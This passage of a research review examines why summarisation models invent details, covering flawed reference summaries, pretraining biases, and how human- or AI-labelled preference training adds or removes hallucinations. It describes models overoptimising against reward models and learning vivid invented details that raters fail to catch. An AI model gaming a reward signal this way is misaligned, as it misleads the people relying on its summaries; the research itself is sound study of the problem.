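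CNN/Daily Mail references also contain facts that are not in the articles. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 references that their labellers had rated far below the article's first three sentences, and found new information in 10 of them. They suspect this is because the news sites wrote the references as highlights rather than straightforward summaries. Because these 20 had unusually low ratings, the 50% rate does not apply to the whole dataset.

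### Removing the extra facts from the training data

A more direct test is to remove the unsupported facts from the references and train again. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, did this with records from a Boston hospital. Each source was the doctors' account of a patient's stay, and the reference summary was the instructions the patient received on leaving.

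Two final-year medical students compared 100 of these doctor-written summaries with their sources and found 286 hallucinations. All but 15 were unsupported statements rather than contradictions. Most were probably not mistakes by the doctors. Like the Reddit poster, a doctor may know things that are missing from the source, because they appear elsewhere in the record, were never written down or changed just before the patient left.

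The researchers then removed or replaced the unsupported statements by hand. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on the 100 original summaries and another on the 100 cleaned ones. Both copies summarised the same 20 new cases, and the annotators checked the summaries without knowing which model had written each one. Cleaning the training summaries reduced the average from 2.60 hallucinations per summary to 1.55.

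The model trained on cleaned summaries wrote summaries about as long as those of the model trained on the original ones (96 words against 98) and left out about as many key facts (3.73 against 3.77), so it did not achieve this by writing less. In one example, the model trained on the original summaries told a patient to increase a diabetes drug to 1000 mg twice a day, a dose that was not in the source. The model trained on cleaned summaries didn't mention a dose, but both models wrongly told the patient to continue antibiotics at home.

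The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only 20 cases. The difference of 1.05 has a standard error of about 0.7 if the two sets of summaries are treated as independent. Comparing the models case by case would probably be more precise, since both summarised the same patients. The researchers also tested GPT-4 without fine-tuning, with either five example summaries in its prompt or none. It averaged 0.70 hallucinations with original examples, 0.40 with cleaned ones and 0.45 with none, but these differences are too small to mean much.

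The experiment still gives the best evidence here that extra facts in references cause hallucinations, because the researchers changed the references and kept the model the same. Its result fits with a 2026 clinical experiment, covered in a later section, in which imitating clinicians' summaries raised a model's error rate. However, cleaning the references left more than half of the hallucinations, so the references cannot be the only cause.

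### Expectations from pretraining

A model trained on a large part of the internet learns which facts tend to go together. In the closest controlled study of invented personal attributes, *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) examined one such association, between people's names and their nationalities. They collected the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies of more than 9,000 people from 15 countries. Every paragraph gave the person's full name and nationality.

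The researchers replaced the subject's name in a biography with the name of somebody from another country and left the rest unchanged. One biography described Antoine Richard, a former athlete from France who won the French 100 metres title five times. After the researchers renamed him Naoki Tsukahara, the summariser wrote that he "was born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother". The biography mentioned neither his birthplace nor his parents.

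The researchers tested 400 altered biographies for each pair of countries and counted a hallucination whenever the summary gave the nationality associated with the inserted name instead of the one in the text. The two main summarisers, BART and PEGASUS, were pretrained models fine-tuned on XSum. The table shows the percentage of summaries with a hallucinated nationality, by the region of the inserted name. The second and third rows show versions of BART in which fine-tuning changed fewer parameters.

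| Summariser | Americas | Europe | Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, fully fine-tuned | 2.8% | 13.1% | 27.1% | 3.7% |
| BART, small added modules (adapters) only | 2.1% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 1.4% |
| BART, last layer only | 0.7% | 3.0% | 11.6% | 1.0% |
| PEGASUS, fully fine-tuned | 0.6% | 1.4% | 4.6% | 1.6% |

When given European names, BART hallucinated a nationality in 21% of summaries if the biography was of an Asian or African person, but in only 6% if it was of an American or European.

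BART might have memorised the Wikipedia pages of the people whose names the researchers inserted, so they repeated the test with names from outside Wikipedia. They found a similar pattern, with hallucination rates of 4% for German names, 2% for French, 26% for Chinese and 32% for Vietnamese.

To link the errors to pretraining, they had the models complete the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of ___" before any fine-tuning. BART chose the expected country for 71% of Asian names, 55% of European names, 35% of African names and 14% of names from the Americas. Across countries, the more reliably a model predicted the nationality from a name, the more often its fine-tuned version hallucinated that nationality in summaries. The rank correlation was about 0.8 for both BART and PEGASUS, where 1 would mean that the two rankings of countries were identical.

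The researchers don't know why Asian names had the strongest effect. One of their suggestions is that Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese each belong mainly to one country, whereas Swahili is a national language of both Kenya and Tanzania. Another possibility is that the training data contains stereotyped descriptions of Asian people.

Fine-tuning affected how often the pretrained model's expectation appeared in the summary. PEGASUS copied about eight words at a time from the source and BART about two, so PEGASUS had fewer chances to invent details. Fine-tuning BART on CNN/Daily Mail or New York Times summaries instead of XSum also lowered the rates, but the same nationalities remained the most affected, and the correlation with the pretrained model's predictions rose to over 0.9. *AdvSumm* (2025) repeated the test with a method that adds disturbances during fine-tuning to make the model more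 robust. The rates for Asian nationalities fell well below those of ordinary BART, though they rose slightly for a few pairs of countries.

Most of the errors Ladhak and colleagues counted contradicted the source, which stated the person's nationality. When a model invents an age in a summary of a post that gives none, nothing in the post contradicts the age the model expects. This kind of error could therefore be more likely than the nationality errors, but they did not measure this. They also tested only one attribute, on models that are now old and small.

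### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what a model learns from training examples that it lacks the knowledge to answer. When it knows the relevant facts, fine-tuning can connect the question to the right answer. When it doesn't, it can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. The researchers call this a "blind guess" and define it as

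P_unf = the distribution P(y) that minimises Σ L(P(y), s_i)

The sum is over the unfamiliar training examples, y is a possible answer, s_i is the training signal for example i (in supervised fine-tuning, the correct answer), and L is the loss. P(y) does not depend on the question, so the model gives the same mix of answers to every sufficiently unfamiliar question.

They tested this on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, measuring how unfamiliar a question was by how badly the model answered it before fine-tuning. In one multiple-choice experiment, the correct answers to familiar training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but the correct answers to unfamiliar ones were always B or C. As new questions became less familiar, the fine-tuned model moved towards an even split between B and C.

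In another experiment, Kang and colleagues replaced the training answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know". The model then gave that reply more often as new questions became less familiar. A control model was trained with just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned to random questions. It gave the reply about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions. The 2025 version of the paper also reports results from a second model, Mistral 7B, that support the idea.

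Reinforcement learning can teach a model either to guess or to be cautious, depending on the rewards. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. A model that is right with probability a scores 5a − 3 on average by answering, which is −1.75 for a random guess among four options. When declining to answer also scored −3, guessing had the higher expected score, and the model guessed. When declining scored 0, answering had the higher expected score only if the model was more than 60% likely to be right, and it learned to decline unfamiliar questions.

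For longer texts, Kang and colleagues needed a reward model to judge whether statements were true, but reward models also guess when they cannot verify a statement. If a reward model's training data includes true statements it cannot verify, it can learn to give high scores to unfamiliar claims, including false ones. The researchers therefore trained what they call a conservative reward model on answers from the same pretrained model they were going to improve. Those answers were mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

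They compared it with a standard reward model trained on answers from GPT-3.5. An automatic fact-checker labelled both sets of answers. On biographies, 47% of the facts were true after supervised fine-tuning alone, 53% after reinforcement learning with the standard reward model and 64% with the conservative one. On the plots of books and films, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%. The conservative version produced about as many true facts as the standard one and far fewer false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the supervised model described a yellow dog living with a boy called Jimmy, while the conservatively trained one mentioned only short films with puppets.

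In these tasks, the models answered questions or wrote biographies and plots from memory, with no source text to summarise. The findings bear on summarisation because a model cannot determine an anonymous poster's age if the post leaves it out, so a TL;DR that gives the age is an extreme case of an unfamiliar training example. On Kang and colleagues' account, the summariser would learn to produce the sort of age that such TL;DRs contain. Omitting the age makes a summariser much less unhelpful than refusing to answer makes a question-answering system, so in principle this habit should be easier to train away.

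### Traces inside the model

Some recent studies look for the source of these errors inside the model. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) examines attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words when it writes the next one. A model fine-tuned on new facts about people attended to their names differently from a model fine-tuned only on facts it already knew. Adding a few known facts late in training restored the attention and reduced the errors. This may explain how unfamiliar examples do harm, though the study again tested biographical questions, not summaries.

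*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) examines what happens when a text contradicts something the model remembers, much as the altered biographies did. Certain attention heads, small components of the attention mechanism, influence whether the model repeats the text or its memory. Strengthening or weakening them changed how often the model repeated each. Different heads mattered for different subjects, especially in larger models, so adjusting a single head is unlikely to fix every kind of invented detail.

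In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a news article followed by a summary sentence that was either faithful or hallucinated, and recorded the numbers inside the model at the final full stop. A weighted sum of those numbers distinguished the two kinds of sentence almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.97 on XSum and 0.99 on CNN/Daily Mail, but scored only 0.75 on short stories with a logical contradiction at the end. They also report that strengthening or weakening this signal in a model while it writes changes how often it hallucinates.

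Language models therefore contain usable information about whether a source supports a sentence, but they still write unsupported ones. However, GPT-4.1 wrote the study's hallucinated news sentences on request, and such errors may be easier to recognise than those a summariser makes by itself. The study also shows how a model represents an unsupported detail, but none of the three studies traces an invented detail in a summary back to the training data.

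### The invented age

These causes may explain "I'm 20 years old" in the summary from Lee and colleagues. Reddit users often give their age and sex in a short code, particularly when they ask for relationship advice, the dataset's main subject. Stiennon and colleagues print an example post that begins "Hey Reddit! I (20M) would like some tips", where "20M" means that the writer is a 20-year-old man. A model trained on thousands of such posts and their TL;DRs could easily learn that a person asking for help states an age, and that 20 is a common one.

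The post that Lee and colleagues' model summarised also made 20 a sensible guess for the writer's age. The writer depended on their parents for medical insurance, which suggests a teenager or a young adult. The number could have come from an expectation learned in pretraining, just as a birthplace in Tokyo came from a Japanese name.

This is an inference, and nobody has tested it on that model. Stiennon and colleagues' example counts slightly against it, because neither the poster's own TL;DR nor the two model summaries printed beside it repeat the age. To test it, researchers could first count how many TL;DRs state an age that is missing from the post, then remove those ages, retrain the summariser and see whether it invents fewer. They could also change the clues in a post, such as by replacing the parents' insurance with a pension, and check whether the invented age rises.

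Even if the explanation is right, it does not account for why only one of Lee and colleagues' two models invented an age for this post. Both had learned from Reddit users' own TL;DRs before they received different preference training.

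## Does training on human preferences add or remove invented details?

Training on human preferences has both added and removed invented details. In the first two of three early OpenAI projects, it made summaries more accurate. In the third, on tasks such as summarisation, the finished model made things up more than twice as often as a version trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. Which effect occurs depends on what the labellers penalise and how often the model invents details before preference training.

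### Accuracy by copying

In the first project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained copies of GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, in three ways. One copy learned to imitate reference summaries. Another skipped this step and went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with a reward model trained on 60,000 human choices. The third had supervised training followed by preference training, which later became the usual order. For each choice, labellers from Scale AI picked the best of four summaries of a text.

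The researchers then read 30 summaries by each model from each of two datasets and counted those that made only statements the source supported.

| Training | Accurate summaries of Reddit posts | Accurate summaries of news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Preferences only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised, then preferences | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

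Preference training had a very large effect on its own but hardly any after supervised training. The rise from 8 to 11 out of 30 on Reddit posts is 10 percentage points with a standard error of about 12, so it could easily be chance.

The accurate model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. A copied sentence cannot add a detail, such as an age, that the source lacks. The model that had supervised training first copied whole sentences only 6% of the time for Reddit and 30% for news. Like the purely supervised model, it paraphrased, often badly, swapping names or joining sentences that didn't belong together. The copying model was somewhat selective about what it copied. It began 28% of its Reddit summaries with the first three words of the post, but only 0.2% when the post opened with a greeting or filler word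 such as "hi" or "so".

One of two explanations Ziegler and colleagues offer for the copying is that it is the easiest way to be accurate. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy and repetition, but the instructions did not mention copying. The pretrained model already copied some of the time, and because those summaries were accurate, training reinforced copying.

The other explanation is that some labellers were taking a shortcut. Checking whether a sentence appears in the post is much quicker than working out whether a paraphrase is right, so labellers who looked mainly for copied text could get through more comparisons. The researchers came to this explanation because the first one doesn't account for how often labellers preferred copied text to the poster's own TL;DR. They preferred the copying model's summary for 96% of posts, and the post's first three sentences for 97%.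 Labellers also often disagreed with the researchers. Given four summaries of a Reddit post, the two groups picked the same one only 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and about 60% among the researchers themselves.

Some of the labellers' dislike of the TL;DRs may have been reasonable. If the writer mentions being 24 only in the TL;DR, a labeller who has only the post cannot know this is true, so it looks invented. Stiennon and colleagues later saw the same thing with news articles, where labellers gave low scores to reference summaries containing facts from outside the article. Preference training can therefore discourage a model from adding details that are not in the source, a habit it learns from supervised training on such references.

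How the researchers collected the labels also mattered. In the main experiments, labellers kept judging new summaries as the model changed. When the reward model learned only from judgements of the original model's summaries, the resulting Reddit summariser was often inaccurate, even with the same number of labels.

### Better marks for accuracy, most of all for coverage

Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first project, tried to bring labellers' choices closer to what the researchers wanted. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their choices throughout. They also used larger models, with up to 6.7 billion parameters, and always started preference training from a supervised model.

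The large preference-trained model took 46% of its wording from the Reddit post, measured by overlap in pairs of adjacent words, compared with 49% for the supervised model of the same size. Copying therefore does not explain the results this time.

Labellers rated the summaries from 1 to 7 on four qualities:

- **coverage**, how much of the post's important information the summary includes
- **accuracy**, whether the post supports what the summary states
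- **coherence**, how easy the summary is to read without the post
- **overall quality**

The preference-trained models scored higher than the supervised ones on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, with the largest gain in coverage. The large preference-trained model got 7 out of 7 for overall quality on 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model and 23% for the Reddit posters' own TL;DRs.

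This is good evidence that preference training made Reddit summaries more accurate overall, but weaker evidence about invented details. An average score does not show how many summaries contained one. The project's own labellers also gave the scores, so in the evaluation they could have missed any kind of invented detail that they tended to miss during training. The preference-trained summaries were also longer, and differences in length explained about a third of the large model's advantage over the supervised model in overall preference.

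To test the reward model, the researchers asked labellers to improve summaries with the smallest possible edits. The large reward model scored the edited summary above the original 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people preferred it (84.1%). When the researchers reversed the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time, so it was sensitive to at least one kind of contradiction.

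The reward model was less reliable when the better summary was the shorter one. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The simplest way to correct an invented detail such as "I'm 20 years old" is to delete it, so a bias towards longer summaries makes the reward model less likely to score the corrected version higher.

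In another test, the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of reference summaries from r/tifu, a forum for embarrassing stories where posters don't normally ask for advice. The smaller reward model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored the version with the unwanted question higher in about 66% of cases, and the larger one did in about 26%. Most posts in the training data ask for relationship advice, so a closing question usually belongs in the summary, and the smaller model had probably learned to score one highly anywhere. Lee and colleagues' human-trained model added a plea for help along with the age of 20. A reward model with this bias would have rewarded the plea, but nobody has tested their reward model for it.

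Labellers also accepted inaccuracy, knowingly or not, in return for coverage. In one post, a bride-to-be, whose mother had left her, worried that she would cry while trying on wedding dresses. One summary said she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she never expressed, and doubts about her bridal party. The other was entirely accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Four of seven labellers chose the inaccurate summary. The researchers picked this case to illustrate the conflict, so it doesn't show how common such choices are.

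### Too much of the same training

The benefits also depend on how strongly developers optimise the model against the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an earlier reward model, lowering the KL penalty so that some could drift much further from the supervised model than others. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries.

At first, the summaries improved as the policy drifted. Then labellers liked them less and less, although the reward model predicted the opposite. By the end, its predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The most extreme policy whose summaries the researchers print had a KL divergence of 250, compared with 14 for the final large model. Its summaries still gave the gist of the post but were long and full of oddities, much like the garbled summary about gymnastics.

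The labellers in this experiment judged overall preference, so it is unknown at what point accuracy began to fall. Even so, training with the same labels and reward model can improve summaries under a strong KL penalty and worsen them under a weak one.

### InstructGPT and the model before it

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to almost any written request. They started from GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning and ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT.

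Some of the prompts Ouyang and colleagues used to compare GPT-3 and InstructGPT were closed-domain tasks, such as summarisation, in which the answer should contain only information from the input. Labellers judged that GPT-3 made something up in 41% of its answers to these prompts and InstructGPT in 21%. The paper presents this as an improvement in truthfulness.

GPT-3, however, had received neither supervised fine-tuning nor preference training, so this comparison cannot show which of the two helped. The paper has a bar chart that includes the supervised model, but the caption compares the preference-trained models only with GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the blog post that announced the models, gives numbers for all three stages. In the table below, the second column comes from closed-domain tasks and the third from TruthfulQA, a set of questions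 designed to elicit popular misconceptions.

| Model | Answers with invented content | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% | 0.224 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.8% | 0.206 |
| InstructGPT | 17.2% | 0.413 |

Commentators have often repeated that the supervised model did better than the preference-trained one, and OpenAI's figures support this. Supervised fine-tuning removed about four fifths of the invented content, but after preference training the model had more than twice as much as the supervised one. The blog post gives a lower rate for InstructGPT than the paper's 21%, perhaps because they cover different models or model sizes, but both rates are well above the supervised model's 7.8%.

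On TruthfulQA the pattern is reversed. Supervised fine-tuning made little difference, while InstructGPT scored twice as high. A model can thus become more truthful about the world while becoming less faithful to the text it is given. But Lin, Gao and colleagues found in a 2024 NeurIPS paper that the usual combination of supervised and preference training often led models to state more false facts.

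The labelling instructions are one likely reason for the increase in invented content. Contractors put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness when they labelled the training data, but Ouyang and colleagues reversed that order for the final evaluation. The reward model was therefore trained on different priorities from those used to judge the result. Even in the evaluation, labellers were told to rate a much more helpful answer higher if it was only slightly less truthful and the stakes were low, which could easily be true of a casual summary with an invented detail.

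The supervised model also had better examples than a summariser trained on Reddit posts does. Contractors wrote its example answers specifically for training, mostly for prompts that contractors had also written. They had no private knowledge like that of a Reddit poster who gives their age only in the TL;DR. This would help explain why the model invented so little after supervised training, and why preference training had more room to add invented details than to remove them, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

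The rates are per answer, so differences in answer length may also have contributed. Summarisation was only part of the closed-domain work, which also included answering questions about a passage and extracting information from it.

An example from the paper shows how invented details can seem helpful. The prompt asked for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed courgettes, which gave no quantities except half a cup of cheese. The contractor's example answer just listed the ingredients. InstructGPT's list included eight courgettes, a pound of minced beef, eight ounces of mushrooms and a quarter of a cup of ketchup. A shopper might well prefer the second list, and only someone who checked the recipe would find that the amounts were invented. The paper doesn't show the supervised model's answer, so the example cannot show that preference training caused the error.

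### How a slight preference changes the odds

The reward model gives each summary a single score, so it can learn to score summaries slightly higher for an invented detail that makes them more vivid, if most labellers don't notice that it is invented. Reinforcement learning can then make the detail much more common, even though the difference in score is small.

Take the objective that Lee and colleagues used. Reinforcement learning makes the following as large as possible on average:

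(1 − β) r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) )

Here π is the policy, and the other symbols mean the same as before. When π is the best possible policy, moving a little probability from one summary to another brings no gain. This requires the expression above to have the same value for every summary of a given post. Rearranging gives

π(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) · exp( (1 − β) r(x, y) / β )

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Ziegler and colleagues give the same formula for their objective, which has no factor of 1 − β.

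Now compare two summaries that are identical except that one includes "I'm 20 years old". Let δ be the amount by which the age raises the reward. Dividing one probability by the other shows that training multiplies the odds of including the age by

exp( (1 − β) δ / β )

With β = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the exponent is 0.95 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1.9, and the factor is about 6.7. If the supervised model states an age in 2% of its summaries of such a post, the odds are 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.0204. Multiplying by 6.7 gives odds of 0.136, or a probability of 12%. If the age lowers the reward by the same amount, the factor is 0.15 and the probability falls to 0.3%.

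A δ of 0.1 is a very weak preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labellers would choose the summary with the age 52.5% of the time. The table shows other values of δ, again for β = 0.05 and a detail that starts at 2%.

| Change in reward, δ | Labellers choosing the summary with the detail | Probability of the detail at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 55.0% | 48% |
| +0.1 | 52.5% | 12% |
| +0.05 | 51.2% | 5% |
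| 0 | 50.0% | 2% |
| −0.05 | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| −0.1 | 47.5% | 0.3% |
| −0.2 | 45.0% | 0.05% |

Developers would struggle to detect such a preference in their data. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 52.5% from an even split, they would need about 3,100 comparisons of summaries that differed only in this detail. A stronger penalty reduces the effect. With β = 0.2, a δ of 0.1 raises the probability only from 2% to about 3%, but this penalty would also hold back most of the improvements the developers want.

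The sign of δ depends on how often labellers notice the invention. Suppose that labellers who miss it choose the summary with the age 55% of the time, because it sounds more personal, and that those who notice it do so 25% of the time. If one labeller in ten notices, the summary with the age wins 52% of comparisons, and its probability at the optimum rises from 2% to about 8.5%. If three in ten notice, it wins 46%, and the probability falls to about 0.1%. The probability stays at 2% if one in six notices. Two teams with the same opinion of invented ages could therefore push a model in opposite directions because one team reads more carefully. A later section covers experiments on what raters overlook.

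In practice, training stops before the model reaches the best possible policy. Ziegler and colleagues measured the gap on a simpler task, continuing a passage of fiction in a positive tone, where they knew the true reward and could estimate the best policy. After two million continuations, their policy was still well short of the best one, though more training closed most of the gap.

Rare details probably change even more slowly. Stiennon and colleagues updated their large model after every 256 summaries. A detail with a probability of 2% would appear in about five of these, and the scores of those five would vary for many other reasons. It would take a great many batches for a difference of 0.1 to affect the policy. The calculation therefore gives the direction and strength of the pull, but actual changes would be smaller.

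It also assumes that the reward model can distinguish real details from invented ones. A reward model that scores summaries higher for stating any age, without checking it against the post, gives the same bonus to real and invented ages. When the post gives no age, the policy can earn that bonus only by inventing one.

### Measurements before and after preference training

If the labels determine whether training adds or removes invented details, preference pairs that differ only in faithfulness should make a summariser more faithful. *TrueBrief* tests this with pairs that need no human judgement. In each pair, the preferred summary is the reference, and the rejected one is a copy into which a program has inserted errors. The program can create contradictions by swapping names and other specifics, or add details by having a language model rewrite a sentence to include baseless information.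 The inserted error always has a negative δ.

Direct preference optimisation on such pairs made models with fewer than 3 billion parameters markedly more faithful, but its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning shrank as models got larger. The method also treats the reference summary as correct, so with Reddit TL;DRs it would still reward any age or city that the poster added to the summary from their own knowledge.

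*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) measures how strongly models favour a faithful summary when given it alongside an unfaithful one. It repeats this measurement at successive stages of training, including DPO and a later round of reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers.

The effect of DPO depended on the subject. On safety-related material, the models' preference for faithful summaries dropped sharply at the DPO stage and did not recover during later reinforcement learning. On the other two kinds of material, which tested general capability and subjective content, the preference dropped little or not at all at the DPO stage, and by the end of training it was stronger than in the original pretrained model. The researchers attribute the difference to the safety training. Safety examples may reward a model for softening or leaving out disturbing content that a faithful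 summary would need to keep.

The experiment measures which of two existing summaries a model favours, not how many details the model would invent in its own summaries. The preference labels in the DPO stage also may not have come from people. But the experiment follows the same models from one stage to the next, unlike the comparison of InstructGPT with GPT-3, and it shows that a single round of preference training can have different effects on different texts.

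A fair comparison of human and AI labels has to use the same kind of source text and start both policies from the same supervised model. Otherwise, a difference in invented details could come from the source text or the starting model rather than the labels.

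## Did AI-labelled training hallucinate less than human-labelled training?

The idea that AI-labelled training reduces hallucination comes from the experiment by Lee and colleagues. They used reinforcement learning to train two small PaLM 2 models from the same fine-tuned summariser, one with human labels and one with AI labels. They published three pairs of summaries in which only the model trained with human labels had invented something. But they did not count how often this happened, and a blind ranking of 70 examples showed no significant difference. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment and measured hallucination.

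### How closely the AI labels matched human ones

Lee and colleagues found that the AI labeller, the much larger PaLM 2 Large, agreed with the human label on 78% of 2,851 pairs from OpenAI's preference data. For comparison, OpenAI estimated that people agree with one another 73% to 77% of the time. This comparison probably makes the model look better than it should, because the researchers measured agreement only on pairs where the human labeller had been fairly confident. They included less certain pairs when they produced labels for training.

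The researchers tried several versions of the labeller's instructions, and defining accuracy and the other criteria in them made little difference to the agreement.

| Instructions to PaLM 2 Large | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Short request to pick the better summary | 76.1% |
| Short request, with an explanation before the choice | 77.5% |
| Full definitions of accuracy and the other criteria | 77.4% |
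| Full definitions, with an explanation before the choice | 78.0% |
| Full definitions and eight worked examples | 69.8% |

Once the labeller was explaining its choices, the definitions raised its agreement with human labellers by only half a percentage point, and each figure has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The labeller may still have applied the definition of accuracy. Human labellers weigh accuracy against several other qualities, so a labeller that became stricter about invented details might agree with them less.

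The labeller's size mattered more. Agreement fell to 73.8% with PaLM 2 Small and 62.7% with PaLM 2 Extra-Small, compared with 50% for guessing.

Averaging the two presentation orders removes position bias, but it can also leave the reward model with nothing to learn from a pair about which summary is better. When PaLM 2 Large chose the same position in both orders, it nearly always chose the first. Suppose it gives whichever summary comes first a probability of 0.8. Each summary then gets 0.8 in one order and 0.2 in the other, so both average 0.5.

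### What the raters preferred

For each post, three raters ranked the different models' summaries from best to worst, and the researchers calculated win rates from these rankings. The raters' agreement was between 0.6 and 0.7 on Kendall's W, where 1 means identical rankings.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first model | After correcting for length |
|---|---|---|
| AI-trained against supervised | 71% | 59% |
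| Human-trained against supervised | 73% | 61% |
| AI-trained against human-trained | 50% | 47% |

Correcting for length matters because the AI-trained summaries averaged 164 characters and the human-trained ones 161, against 132 for the supervised model. For each comparison, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two lengths, and used it to estimate the win rate for summaries of equal length. The correction removed more than half of each preference-trained model's advantage over the supervised model. The researchers call the method imperfect because it assumes the regression has captured how length affects people's judgements.

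Summaries from the AI-trained and human-trained models were almost the same length on average, so length is unlikely to explain a difference in how often they contain invented details.

The 50% tie is compatible with one model hallucinating twice as often as the other. Suppose the human-trained model hallucinated in 10% of summaries and the AI-trained one in 5%, independently of each other. If raters always preferred the faithful summary when only one was faithful, and otherwise chose at random, the AI-trained model would win 52.5% of the time. The first version of the paper, from 2023, describes 1,200 ratings, which give a win rate a standard error of at least 1.4 points, so a 50% result doesn't rule out a difference this large. If raters missed some of the errors, the expected win rate would be even closer to 50%.

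Lee and colleagues ran several other comparisons that could have tested the effect of labels on hallucination, but they report only preferences or harmlessness:

- They trained two AI-labelled policies that differed only in the labeller's instructions. Raters preferred the policy whose labeller had the full definitions and explained its choices to the one whose labeller had the short request, by 59% to 41% (55% to 45% after correcting for length). A count of invented details in the same summaries would have shown whether better instructions also made the policy more faithful.
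- When the labeller was as small as the policy, the resulting summaries still beat the supervised model's 68% of the time. Labels that often disagree with people's can therefore improve a summariser's overall quality, which makes a high win rate weak evidence that a labeller notices small errors.
- In direct RLAIF, where the labeller scores each new summary during training, the policy beat the supervised model 74% of the time. Raters preferred it to the policy with a same-size labeller and an ordinary reward model 60% of the time.
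- A reward model trained on human and AI labels together did no better than one trained on human labels alone. The two policies won 71% and 74% of comparisons with the supervised model, a difference that was not significant.

AI labels did clearly better than human labels on one task, holding a conversation without giving harmful answers. Raters judged 88% of the AI-trained model's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-trained model and 64% for the supervised one. The labeller in that experiment only had to say which of two responses was more harmful. In the summarisation experiment, it had to consider accuracy together with coverage, coherence and overall quality, so the harmlessness result doesn't show that AI labels reduce invented details.

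### The three printed hallucinations

The researchers also read summaries by both models. Many were similar, but they noticed that the human-trained model sometimes hallucinated when the AI-trained one did not. They give three examples.

| Subject of the post | AI-trained summary | Human-trained summary |
|---|---|---|
| A feared heart problem | Gives no age | Adds "I'm 20 years old" and a plea for help |
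| Sleeping through a class on Rosh Hashanah | Ends with the writer going back to sleep until 1 pm | Adds "I'm a lazy f***" |
| Jealousy of girls whom men fall for easily | The writer is often described as "good" | The writer is often described as "boring" |

The age and the insult are added details, and each comes at the end of a summary that otherwise closely matches the AI-trained model's summary. The third case is probably a contradiction, because it replaces one description of the writer with another.

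Lee and colleagues do not print any of the three posts. They explain the error only for the first, and for the other two they just highlight the wrong words in red. A reader therefore cannot check whether the student called themselves lazy somewhere in the post, or whether "boring" appeared alongside "good".

The examples also don't show how often each model hallucinates. If the two models were equally likely to produce the only hallucination in a pair, the same model would produce it in all three pairs 25% of the time. And the researchers chose these examples to illustrate a pattern they had already noticed, rather than at random.

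The researchers noticed a second pattern, which favoured the human-trained model. The AI-trained summaries were sometimes less coherent or grammatical, with run-on sentences and clipped phrases such as "Broke up with girl 1". They wrote that more systematic analysis was needed to establish whether either pattern held at scale.

The wording of the claim changed between versions of the paper. A caption in the 2023 version says that the human-trained policy "tends to hallucinate more frequently", which implies a difference in rates. A later caption says only that it "sometimes hallucinates" when the AI-trained policy does not. The main text of one version reverses the claim to "RLAIF hallucinates when RLHF does not". This must be a slip, because the next sentence describes hallucinations in the human-trained summaries and the example that follows is the invented age. Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives*,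 a software company's guide to these methods, repeats the reversed sentence as a finding.

Lee and colleagues don't mention hallucination in the abstract of their published paper or in the text of their 2024 conference slides. In both, they present the main result as comparable performance at a lower cost. They estimated that an AI label cost about 6 cents and a human one about 67 cents.

### Errors in the AI-trained summaries

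The AI-trained model also made mistakes. Its summary that gave the computer's price as 7000 kroner, wrongly including the monitor, comes from the paper's main example of good summaries. The researchers put "7000kr" in bold as an important detail the supervised model had left out. They were showing how much the summary covered and may not have checked the figure. If they missed an error in a summary they chose to display, they could have missed others when they informally read the two models' outputs.

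The AI-trained model's summaries may also contain invented questions. Lee and colleagues print seven pairs of summaries, in which six of the AI-trained model's summaries end with a question, compared with four of the human-trained model's. For a post about two former girlfriends, the human-trained model's summary ends with "Why?", while the AI-trained model's continues with "How do I get over this? Any advice?"

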